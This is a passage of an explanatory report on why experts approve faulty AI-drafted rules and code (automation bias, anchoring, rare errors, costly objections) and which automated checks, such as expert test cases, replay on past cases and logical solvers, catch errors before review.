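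The tool's scores were more useful than its reasons. Among the submissions it passed automatically, those it had given a higher chance of passing tended to get higher marks from people at the next stage. So a language model's stated confidence can help rank cases, though this correlation doesn't show that its percentages are calibrated.

### Cheaper to check than to work out?

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives a more hopeful account, in which the researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. In an earlier experiment, an AI system summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the answer by studying the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, so Vasconcelos finds it unsurprising that people just accepted the answer.

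One can write the idea as a rough condition. A check is worth making if

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided

Suppose a reviewer expects one rule in ten to be wrong and would spend an hour to avoid approving a wrong one. A check that always finds the error is then worth at most six minutes of the reviewer's time. Working out the rule from the firm's policy takes twenty minutes, so the reviewer approves the draft unchecked. An explanation that takes fifteen minutes to verify doesn't change this, because that is still longer than six minutes. An explanation that takes one minute to verify makes checking worthwhile and should reduce the reviewer's trust in wrong rules.

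The condition also applies to a short explanation that would read just as well if the rule were wrong. Such an explanation has almost no chance of revealing an error, so reading it wastes even the ten seconds it takes, and the reviewer may feel that they have checked the rule when they haven't.

The MIT Solve results fit this account better than they first appear to. Explanations raised screeners' agreement with the model's recommendations on matters of judgement, where they had nothing definite to check the explanations against. On factual criteria, such as whether there was a prototype, screeners could check the application, and explanations made no clear difference. Screeners who clicked around more in the application were more likely to overrule a factual rejection if they had an explanation. This last finding is only suggestive, because screeners who already doubted the recommendation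 may have clicked more.

These results fit the account, but they don't support its practical promise that easy checks reduce over-trust, because explanations didn't visibly reduce agreement even on the factual criteria. The medical students' results are harder still to interpret. One could argue that the students followed bad advice because an explanation of a diagnosis is as hard to check as the diagnosis. But if every explanation that fails counts as too hard to check, no result could show that the account is wrong.

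A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would first measure how long people take to verify an answer with and without each kind of explanation. Researchers would then plant errors to see whether the explanations that save the most time also help people catch more errors.

### Reasons for a rule

Rules are a promising place to try checkable explanations because many have a written source and a program can run them on past cases. The table compares four things the model might supply with its draft, using the earlier example of an invoice rule that sets the limit at 5,000 when the firm's policy sets it at 8,000.

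| What comes with the rule | What the reviewer can do with it | Would it expose the wrong limit? |
|---|---|---|
| "Large invoices from new suppliers carry a higher risk of fraud" | Agree or disagree | No, it suits either limit |
| "90% sure" | Compare it with how often the model was right at 90% before | Only if the score is usually lower for wrong limits |
| "Limit taken from section 4 of the purchasing policy" | Open section 4 and compare the numbers | Yes |
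| An invoice for 6,000 that the rule holds and the policy lets through | Apply the policy to that invoice | Yes |

The sentence about fraud is persuasive because it is true, but it is irrelevant to the number. A reviewer can test any explanation by asking whether it would have to change if the rule were different. No published study appears to have compared how these kinds of explanation affect expert reviewers of rules, so the case for references and failing examples rests on the argument about cost and on the poor record of free-text rationales elsewhere.

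A reference to a clause helps only if the reviewer reads the clause. An unread reference may persuade the reviewer even more than a general reason would, because it looks as though someone has already checked the rule. Cases where the rule fails have to come from running the rule, because a model asked to illustrate its own draft could pick invoices that the draft handles well.

References help the reviewer least when a draft rule leaves out an exception. If section 4 sets the limit and section 7 exempts utilities, a draft that omits the exemption can still cite section 4 correctly. The reviewer opens section 4, finds the right number and approves the rule, which then wrongly holds the electricity company's first bill.

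## Why do experts approve wrong output?

A reviewer can check a rule and still approve it wrongly, for example by finding the right limit in section 4 but never reaching the exemption in section 7. Other reviewers approve a wrong rule because they hardly read it, because they use the model's version as their starting point, or because objecting would take them half an hour.

Researchers described automation bias first in aviation and later in medicine, long before language models. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for the idea that people often trust a system blindly instead of staying alert and searching for information. They also cite a review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) for a list of conditions that may make this worse: inexperience with the task, overconfidence, mental load, trust in the system and the design of the screen. Later findings differ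 on how consistently these conditions matter.

### When the drafts are usually right

A reviewer who has read fifty correct drafts has learned that close reading rarely finds anything, so it makes sense to spend the time on other work. As long as the drafts stay correct, nothing alerts the reviewer that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a regular user of AI tools who examined a system's work at first and then decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

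Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

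Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. The table shows participants' progress.

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
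| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases the check was only generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen. After missing a defect, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

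A visible failure may restore attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly, because only six people contributed to the second figure and participants overall did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%).

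People can also check less even when they don't trust the model very much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI system's prediction was confident. They still gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own information. A reviewer who does the same neither looks closely nor makes full use of the model's answer.

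### The draft as a starting point

Even a reviewer who looks closely may use the model's output as the starting point for their own judgment. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first figure they see.

The pathology experiment measured the size of the pull. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the same people judged the same images with an AI system's figure on the screen. The second estimate was roughly

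constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI system's figure

so the system's figure counted almost as much as the expert's own. A pathologist who first said 30% and then saw 10% would typically end up near 20%. This matters because a common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable.

Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. The participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But the AI system was very accurate on only about half of the images, and participants still moved towards its estimate when it was poor, though by less.

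The advice improved the average estimate, but it led to more new errors than corrections when participants judged whether an image was above or below 25%. They went from right to wrong after wrong advice 38 times in 560 judgements, and from wrong to right after good advice 29 times. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without advice, because people often give different figures when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart. No group made the second estimate without advice to check this.

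For half of the images, participants had a ten-second countdown. Reversals were equally frequent with and without it, at 19 in 280 judgements each. The countdown made people rely more on the system, moving 54% of the way towards its figure instead of 48%. In the reversed cases, the average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without, but that gap could be chance because there were only 19 cases in each group.

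A draft rule can anchor a reviewer's judgment. An expert who would have set the invoice limit at 8,000 may see 5,000 in the draft and settle on 6,500. The draft also influences which questions the reviewer asks. If it mentions the supplier's age and the invoice amount, the reviewer thinks about where to set those two limits and may never think about bank details.

### Objecting takes more work than approving

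A reviewer can approve a rule with one click. To reject it, they may have to find the right value, explain the problem and deal with the next draft. This is extra work on top of checking the rule, and it falls only on reviewers who find something wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves. Only the last seven counted, and four of those were wrong. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a statement incorrect.

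Participants who had to enter a value objected less often, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct statements. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore mainly made people object only when they were more suspicious. This matters most when approving a wrong rule does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

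Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants the chance of a bonus for accuracy, but this made no clear difference. One likely reason is that trying harder would not have helped many of them. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions, which were in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen.

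People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct statements. A generally suspicious person does well in a test where four of seven statements are wrong. If only one statement in fifty were wrong, most of the extra objections would be mistaken.

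The first three statements were either all right or all wrong, to test whether a good or bad start would change how people treated the rest, and it did not. This counts against the idea that a few good answers are enough to make people less careful, although seeing three statements in a short paid task is very different from reviewing sound drafts for months.

### When errors are rare

Rare errors are a problem even for a reviewer who stays alert. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage, than when they are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

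Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Reviewer A in the earlier example caught 15 of 20 wrong rules and rejected 3 of 80 sound ones. Suppose that approving a wrong rule and rejecting a sound one do equal harm. A then makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting a rule whenever

(how likely this much suspicion is if the rule is wrong) ÷ (how likely it is if the rule is sound) > share of sound rules ÷ share of wrong rules

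If 20% of the rules are wrong, the right-hand side is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If the model improves and only 2% are wrong, the right-hand side rises to 98 ÷ 2 = 49, so A needs much stronger evidence to reject a rule. The table shows the result for the same sensitivity as before, a d′ of 2.5.

| Wrong rules among the drafts | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 2% | 38% | 0.25% |

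Reviewer A can still tell wrong rules from sound ones as well as before, but now misses most of the wrong ones. This is because A now uses a higher threshold for rejecting rules, not because A is careless. Among 1,000 rules of which 20 are wrong, the old threshold would lead to about 40 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of sound rules, while the new one leads to about 15.

Letting the catch rate fall becomes a serious error when wrong approvals do more harm. If approving a wrong rule is twenty times as bad as rejecting a sound one, A should still catch about 81% of the wrong rules when they make up 2% of the drafts. Catching only 38% would roughly double the total harm. The catch rate could easily fall that far, because reviewers notice every week how few errors turn up but seldom see the damage done by a rule they approved.

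Better drafts still lead to better rules, but A contributes less. When 20% of drafts are wrong, A stops about 15 wrong rules per hundred drafts and lets through about 5. When 2% are wrong, A stops fewer than one and lets through between 1 and 2.

Experiments can easily hide this effect because researchers plant many errors to get enough data. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warning cues with 72 physicians in a trial where half of the cases were faulty.

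### Does it matter that a machine made the mistake?

Anchoring and the difficulty of objecting would also affect someone reviewing a colleague's work, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from automation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* does not establish why experts approve wrong output. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now long out of date. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises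 research for doctors.

Physicians who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty recommendations on three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The effect on those three cases was probably larger, because the averages also include the other three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group averaged about 62% on the cases with faulty recommendations, 23 points below the first.

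Both groups in the trial had advice from the model, so the gap between their scores combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If physicians without any advice would have scored 75% on the three cases, good advice added 10 points and bad advice took away 13, and only the 13-point loss would be harm. The trial's registry entry, in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, nevertheless treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias.

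The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so wrong information may have lowered scores regardless of where it came from. Physicians might have done just as badly after reading the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter.

To settle this, researchers would have to give physicians identical wrong suggestions and randomly attribute them to a model or to an experienced colleague. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the belief that a machine had produced the advice. A third group without advice would show how much harm wrong suggestions do regardless of their supposed source. The researchers should also test correct suggestions, because physicians who follow a machine more readily when it is wrong may also do so when it is right.

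*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians received accurate or inaccurate advice about X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. They rated the advice's quality and made a diagnosis. Wrong advice misled them under either label, so at least part of the harm does not depend on the advice coming from a machine. However, a label can't reproduce every difference between a colleague and a machine. For example, physicians often look at a case themselves before they ask a colleague, and then discuss it together.

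In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared how 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed marks attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right, then entered the mark they thought it deserved. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the exercise deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so it deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

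| Error in the suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI system, rather than a colleague, had given it. Their marks ended up 22% further from the fair mark, a difference of only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the gap was also present under the colleague's label, even though teachers had a list that made the right mark easy to work out. In this experiment, the AI label had a modest effect, and in only one direction.

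Goulas and colleagues think strictness makes an algorithm look competent. The evidence for this is unclear, because the teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's on average, even when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their own marks, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

If the asymmetry extends to rules, experts would be more likely to approve a model's rule when it is too strict, such as one that rejects too many benefit claims. The security experts who reviewed Snort rules give some reason to doubt this, because over-broad conditions were among their main complaints. But they had dealt with false alarms for years, while an official who approves an eligibility rule may never meet the families who are denied benefits under it.

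*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from real clinics. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A program could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This doesn't show that they caught its errors, because the notes could also look alike if the chatbot was usually right and the doctors missed a few mistakes.

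### Outcomes that should have changed their minds

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts lose misplaced trust in an AI system once they see the results, in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease and chose whether to give each one a new drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

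The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and not at all in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
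| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians continued to believe in the classification, and in the second experiment they also believed in a useless drug. Their own choices about whom to treat helped to mislead them. The average physician in that experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those treated recovered. The physicians could discover that the drug did nothing only by comparing these patients with untreated ones, but the group had just six or seven untreated patients.

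An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public. Medical training did not seem to remove it, though the physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease or the drug, because both were invented. No one told them whether the system had passed any tests, and many may have assumed that it had. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human, so it is unclear whether doctors would have trusted a colleague's classification as persistently. Unlike the online participants in the emissions experiment, the physicians in the first experiment showed no clear link between their attitudes to AI and how they treated patients.

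A rule already in use can mislead its reviewer in the same way, because clerks find bad invoices mainly among those the rule holds. Each bad invoice they find looks like a success for the rule, just as uneven checking can inflate the rule's figures in the archive.

### Which kind of expertise protects

Experience with the task itself gives reviewers some protection against approving wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence, a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. When the suggestions were right, radiologists of all experience levels rated between 80% and 82% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on correct output would therefore miss the effect of experience.

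| Study | Type of experience or skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Years in pathology | Each step up through four experience bands meant moving about 6 percentage points less towards the AI system's figure |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python skill | Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Use of AI agents | No link with defects fixed |
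| Goulas and colleagues | Years of teaching | No clear link with the effect of the AI label |
| Goulas and colleagues | Confidence with technology | Clear effect of the AI label on harsh marks only among the more confident, though the two groups may not really differ |

Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The 44 physicians in the trial had 20 hours of training on language models, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

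Knowing the subject probably helps experts catch errors because it gives them something to compare the output with. It should therefore help least when a rule depends on something the expert doesn't know, such as a transitional provision they have never come across.

### From single cases to rules

The strongest evidence is that experts accept wrong output when they see the model's answer before forming their own and when nothing they can see contradicts it. People also let more errors through when objecting has a downside for them. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Long runs of correct output very likely contribute too, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure their effect.

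The programming study is the closest to rule review because its participants judged logic that would apply to many cases, they had no countdown, and the faulty code had already passed automatic checks. However, most of them were not advanced programmers, and many may have felt that little was at stake. Most of those who found a defect had thought of a specific input that the code might handle badly. A reviewer who reads only the text of the invoice rule, and never asks what happens to a utility whose bank details have changed, is likely to miss the error, like the participants who missed the defect in the code.

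Anchoring should also carry over to rule review, because a reviewer who edits a draft starts from its text. The effect of rare errors should carry over too, since it depends on how often drafts are wrong and not on their subject. The countdown result is less relevant to a reviewer who can spend an afternoon on one rule, unless they have a hundred more to review.

The 14-point fall in the physicians' scores isn't a good estimate of how much wrong output would mislead experts reviewing rules. Those physicians had a case in front of them, with symptoms that could contradict the wrong diagnosis. The reviewer of a rule has no such case to check it against. More time makes up for this only if the reviewer uses it to find cases that might contradict the rule.

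## What should be tested before a rule reaches the expert?

A program can look for cases that contradict a rule before an expert reviews it. One example is RuleForge, Amazon's system for drafting rules that detect attacks on newly published software flaws. According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale*, an analyst used to study code that exploited a flaw, write a rule, run it on traffic logs and adjust it until it worked. A second engineer then reviewed the rule. A model and a series of tests now do the analyst's work. An engineer still reviews each rule, but no human author can explain why each condition is in it.

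### From draft to engineer

| Step | What happens | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A model writes five candidate rules for a flaw and revises each up to five times | More attempts give a bad rule more chances to pass |
| Invented requests | The rule must classify at least 8 of 10 correctly | The model wrote the requests and may have mislabelled some |
| Judge | A separate model call must give the rule at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity | The judge belongs to the same model family as the drafter |
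| Recorded traffic | The rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses | A sound rule for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet would match too few |
| Address records | More than 70% of those addresses must have a malicious record | Up to 149 of 500 addresses may have no such record |
| Review | A security engineer approves the rule or sends it back | Amazon publishes no rejection rate or catch rate |

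The two traffic checks apply only to rules that don't look inside the body of a request.

The pass mark of eight allows for mislabelled requests, but it also lets through some over-broad rules. A rule that catches all seven attacks but wrongly flags two of the three harmless requests scores eight. Garg and colleagues point out that descriptions of flaws contain examples of attacks but no harmless requests that resemble them, so the test lacks these difficult cases.

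Amazon first asked the drafting model how confident it was in each rule, but the model's answers always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not separate good rules from bad ones. Asking a judge about specific faults worked better. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the attacks described and the probability that it targets something that tends to accompany the attack rather than the attack itself. Subtracting these from 1 gives the sensitivity and specificity scores, respectively. (Sensitivity here means avoiding missed attacks and is unrelated to d′.) If either score is too low, the judge's reasons go back to the drafting model. Specificity has the higher bar, which fits Amazon's priorities, since a false alarm marks an ordinary user as an attacker.

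On 100 rules, the judge's combined score had a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.75, which means a good rule outscored a bad one about three times out of four. But "good" meant only that the rule had passed the check of address records. An attacker may try many flaws from one address, so a rule that detects a common attacker habit could pass this check and still miss the flaw it was written for. The judge's second question is meant to expose this mistake, but the address records are a poor test of whether it does.

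Garg and colleagues also generated rules for 50 flaws twice, once with the judge and once without. With the judge, the system produced the same number of good rules, but false positives fell by 67% and rules that matched no addresses fell by 71%. They don't give the counts behind these percentages, so either drop could represent a few cases or many. The drafting model also received the judge's reasons in the run with the judge, but only the number of tests passed in the run without it, so better feedback may explain as much of the gain as better filtering.

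The paper compares the judge's reasons with those of experts for nine rules. The reasons matched for six, including one rule whose pattern for detecting database attacks both considered too loose. For the other three, the judge was overconfident and missed limitations that the experts noticed. Nine rules are too few for a reliable rate, but those three are the paper's only direct evidence that experts find faults the judge misses.

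In a small side trial, the model drafted rules from ordinary text, such as a blog post, instead of the structured descriptions it normally receives. It produced rules for eight of ten flaws. People judged four usable, some only after minor changes, and rejected the other four, most often because no rule of this type could have detected the flaw.

### Three checks that find different mistakes

An organisation can also run a rule on test cases that experts wrote in advance, replay it on past cases, and search its logic for conflicts. The table shows how much each check helps with the kinds of mistake described earlier.

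| Mistake | Expert's test cases | Replay on past cases | Logical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or field | Found if a test case falls between the right and wrong values | Found if it changes many decisions | Found only if the condition becomes impossible |
| Over-broad condition | Found if the expert included an ordinary case that matches | Usually found | Missed |
| Invented threshold | Found if a test case falls between the two limits | Shows the effect, but not what the policy requires | Missed |
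| Correlated feature | Found if a test case has the feature without the problem, or the reverse | Often missed, because the old cases share the pattern | Missed |
| Lost exception | Found if the expert thought of the exception | Found if a past case falls under it | Missed, unless another rule contradicts the result |
| Conflict with another rule | Found if a test case meets both rules | Found if a past case meets both rules | Found |
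| Rule never proposed | Found if a test case needs the missing rule | Found if records show bad cases that no rule caught | Can find cases that no rule decides |

### Test cases written before the rule

Simpson and colleagues have experts write test cases that a set of rules must pass before anyone uses it. Each test case gives the facts about an applicant and the expected decision: eligible, ineligible or undetermined. The cases cover ordinary applicants, borderline ones and those for whom one exception overrides another. When someone later revises the rules, the program runs the same cases again to catch any decision that was right before and is now wrong.

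One test case would expose both faulty drafts of the earlier policy, the one with an exception to an exception. The case is an unchecked invoice for 6,000 from a new utility whose bank details have changed. An expert who writes the test cases before seeing a draft can't be influenced by its wording. But an expert who forgets about bank details will not write this case, and both drafts will pass. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are only as thorough as the scenarios they cover, and that a wrong rule could pass by coincidence. They don't report how many wrong rules the tests have stopped.

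Comparing a model's rules with expert-written ones can reveal which rules the model never proposed. Schneider (2025), in *Template-Guided Rule Generation and Evaluation for Data Quality using Large Language Models*, made this comparison on three datasets. The model produced 75% to 100% of the experts' rules, depending on the dataset. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* uses a held-out set of human-written rules as its standard. Such comparisons measure how good a generator is, but they can't check a new rule that has no human-written counterpart.

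A correct test case may not show which reading of an ambiguous policy a draft rule follows. Suppose a policy treats suppliers as new for 30 days but doesn't say whether the 30 days start at registration or at the first order. A supplier that registered ten days ago and first ordered five days ago is new on either reading. A supplier that registered 40 days ago and first ordered 20 days ago is new only if the 30 days start at the first order, so testing the draft on this supplier shows which reading it follows.

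Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had three models write tests for 40 programming tasks, each with instructions that left one question open to two readings. Of the 600 sets of tests, 42.7% had no test that told the two readings apart.

Mitsui's remedy starts with a list of the open questions. For each one, a model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only in how they answer it. The computer runs both on a candidate input and keeps the input only if the results differ. A person then chooses the right result, and the input becomes a permanent test. Two models found an input that produced different results for 92.5% of the tasks. The resulting tests isolated the intended question in 85% of tasks for one model and 90% for the other.

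This method could save an expert a lot of time, because choosing what should happen to one supplier is easier than finding an ambiguity in a page of logic. It still depends on a person or model listing the right questions. Mitsui tested whether the method produces useful tests, but not whether it improves expert review.

### Replay: which decisions would change?

Replay means running a draft rule on past cases and listing every decision it would change. Nobody needs to know which past decisions were right, so replay is useful even when an archive is too poorly labelled to measure rule confidence. It also separates a rule's coverage from its effect. The earlier rule about free email addresses matched 300 invoices but would have changed only 100 decisions.

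*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that uses replay to test rules for correcting an AI system's handling of invoices. An expert explains in ordinary language what the system got wrong on one invoice, and a model drafts a rule to correct it. A program checks the rule's format and whether the rule matches that invoice, then runs it on a sample of other invoices. If the rule also matches invoices it wasn't meant for, the model adds conditions, such as the supplier's name or a range of amounts, and the program tests it again. After up to three rounds, the expert decides whether to approve the rule, and sees a warning if unwanted matches remain. The program enforces this order, so the model can't skip a test.

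The procedure guarantees only that someone has tested a rule on the original invoice and a sample of others before a person approves it. Omran and colleagues overstate this when they say that it guarantees the rule's correctness. If a rule would wrongly match one invoice in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of those invoices (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Adding conditions can also make a rule too narrow. A rule limited to one supplier and to amounts between 6,100 and 6,200 may have no unwanted matches, but it won't correct the same mistake on that supplier's next invoice for 7,000. The report would look clean to the reviewer even though the rule is nearly useless. Omran and colleagues publish no results on how well experts judge the rules that reach them.

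Replay is best at finding mistakes that change many decisions, such as a limit of 500 instead of 5,000. It can't show what a rule would do with a kind of case that has never occurred. Someone also has to judge whether the changed decisions are right, which takes time if there are hundreds. A model can do some of this sorting. Schneider had one classify the records that broke each data quality rule as real errors or harmless oddities, and scored the rules accordingly. When Schneider planted errors in the data, the scores of the rules that should have detected them rose by 41% on average, while those of unaffected rules varied by only 1.7%. The scores therefore respond to real errors, but the test doesn't measure how often the model mistakes an odd but valid record for an error.

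### Conflicts and unreachable rules

A logical check doesn't need past cases. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. To find a conflict, the solver looks for any case that meets the conditions of two rules with incompatible actions:

conditions of rule 1 **and** conditions of rule 2

Suppose rule 1 holds invoices above 5,000 from suppliers added in the last 30 days, and rule 2 pays all electricity bills on arrival. The solver could return a bill for 6,000 from an electricity company added ten days ago. It would find this conflict even if the firm had never changed its electricity company.

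A solver can find unreachable rules. Suppose the software applies the first rule that matches, and the first rule holds every invoice above 5,000. A later rule for invoices above 10,000 can never apply, because all of those invoices match the first rule. That may be harmless if both rules hold the invoice, but not if the later one was meant to alert the finance director. A solver can also search for cases that no rule decides.

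*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) applies a solver to rules that a model extracted from policy documents, to find overlapping rules where one requires what another forbids. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program checks model-written access rules for correct form and contradictions, and a separate model judges whether the rules express what the source meant. A solver can't make that second judgement, because a rule with the wrong limit can still be free of contradictions.

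Solvers can catch more errors where correctness has a mathematical definition. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) describes rules for rewriting expressions in computer programs. A rewrite must not change an expression's result, and a solver found that 36 of 977 model-written candidates (3.7%) broke this requirement, so no expert had to read those 36. A solver can't check invoice rules this way, because an invoice policy has no comparable definition of a correct rule.

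When rules are written in ordinary language, a model has to search for conflicts among them, and the search method greatly affects how much work the expert gets. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of finding conflicts among written rules for how an AI model should behave.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed by people | Reports to read per real conflict |
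|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model directly | 16 | 0 | – |
| Link related rules, then ask about them | 221 | 3 | 74 |
| Link related rules, then have the model verify a conflict in a concrete situation | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |

The last method gave the expert far less to read and still found more real conflicts, though the results can't show how many conflicts every method missed. Mitsui also found that testing rules on concrete cases works better than comparing their texts. In one example, following a new rule changed the result of an earlier decision. Two models asked to reconcile the rules by their wording missed this in all five attempts, but rerunning the test saved from the earlier decision revealed it.

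### Which rules should the expert see first?

Even after these checks, there may be more rules than the experts can read. One sensible order is by the harm that a minute of review is likely to prevent:

chance that the rule is wrong × chance that the expert notices × harm if it takes effect ÷ minutes needed

Suppose one rule refuses payment on 2,000 invoices a year and has a 2% chance of being wrong. Another marks 50 invoices a year for a brief look and has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong rule mishandles every invoice it matches, the first rule is expected to mishandle 40 invoices and the second 10. The expert should usually review the first rule first, especially because wrongly refusing payment does more harm than an unnecessary brief look. Sorting only by a model judge's score would put the second rule first.

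Before the model drafts any rules, Amazon's RuleForge ranks flaws by how serious they appear and whether attackers already exploit them. The model then starts with the highest-ranked flaws.

The expert could also judge single cases instead of rules. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* compared the two in 2024 using INTERVAL, a system that learned to classify texts such as spam messages and film reviews. After each text was labelled, the system proposed a rule that covered it, for instance that news articles containing "prime minister" are about world affairs.

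| How the system spent 100 judgements | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Single texts only | 76.1 |
| Rules only | 78.2 |
| 50 texts and 50 rules | 82.8 |

F1 combines the share of the system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. On average, the mixture remained at least as good as single texts even if judging a rule took 5.2 times as long, though this figure ranged from 2 to 9 across the six datasets. One rule per text produced most of the gain. With up to five rules per text, the score fell slightly to 82.1 because the extra rules were less accurate or repeated what others covered.

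However, no experts took part. A program simulated the expert and accepted a rule if it was right for more than a set share of the texts it covered, which the program checked against correct labels that a real expert wouldn't have. The experiment therefore shows how much an accurate verdict on a rule helps, but not whether people can give one. The rules were also only used to train a classifier, which can still work with a few bad ones, whereas a payment system applies every rule it is given. The language models are also long out of date.

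Mixing rules and cases may still make sense for a different reason. Experts often know more about a particular invoice than about a rule's logic. An expert could decide ten of the invoices whose outcomes would change in a replay before judging the rule. That would take longer per rule, so the organisation would have to send experts fewer rules.

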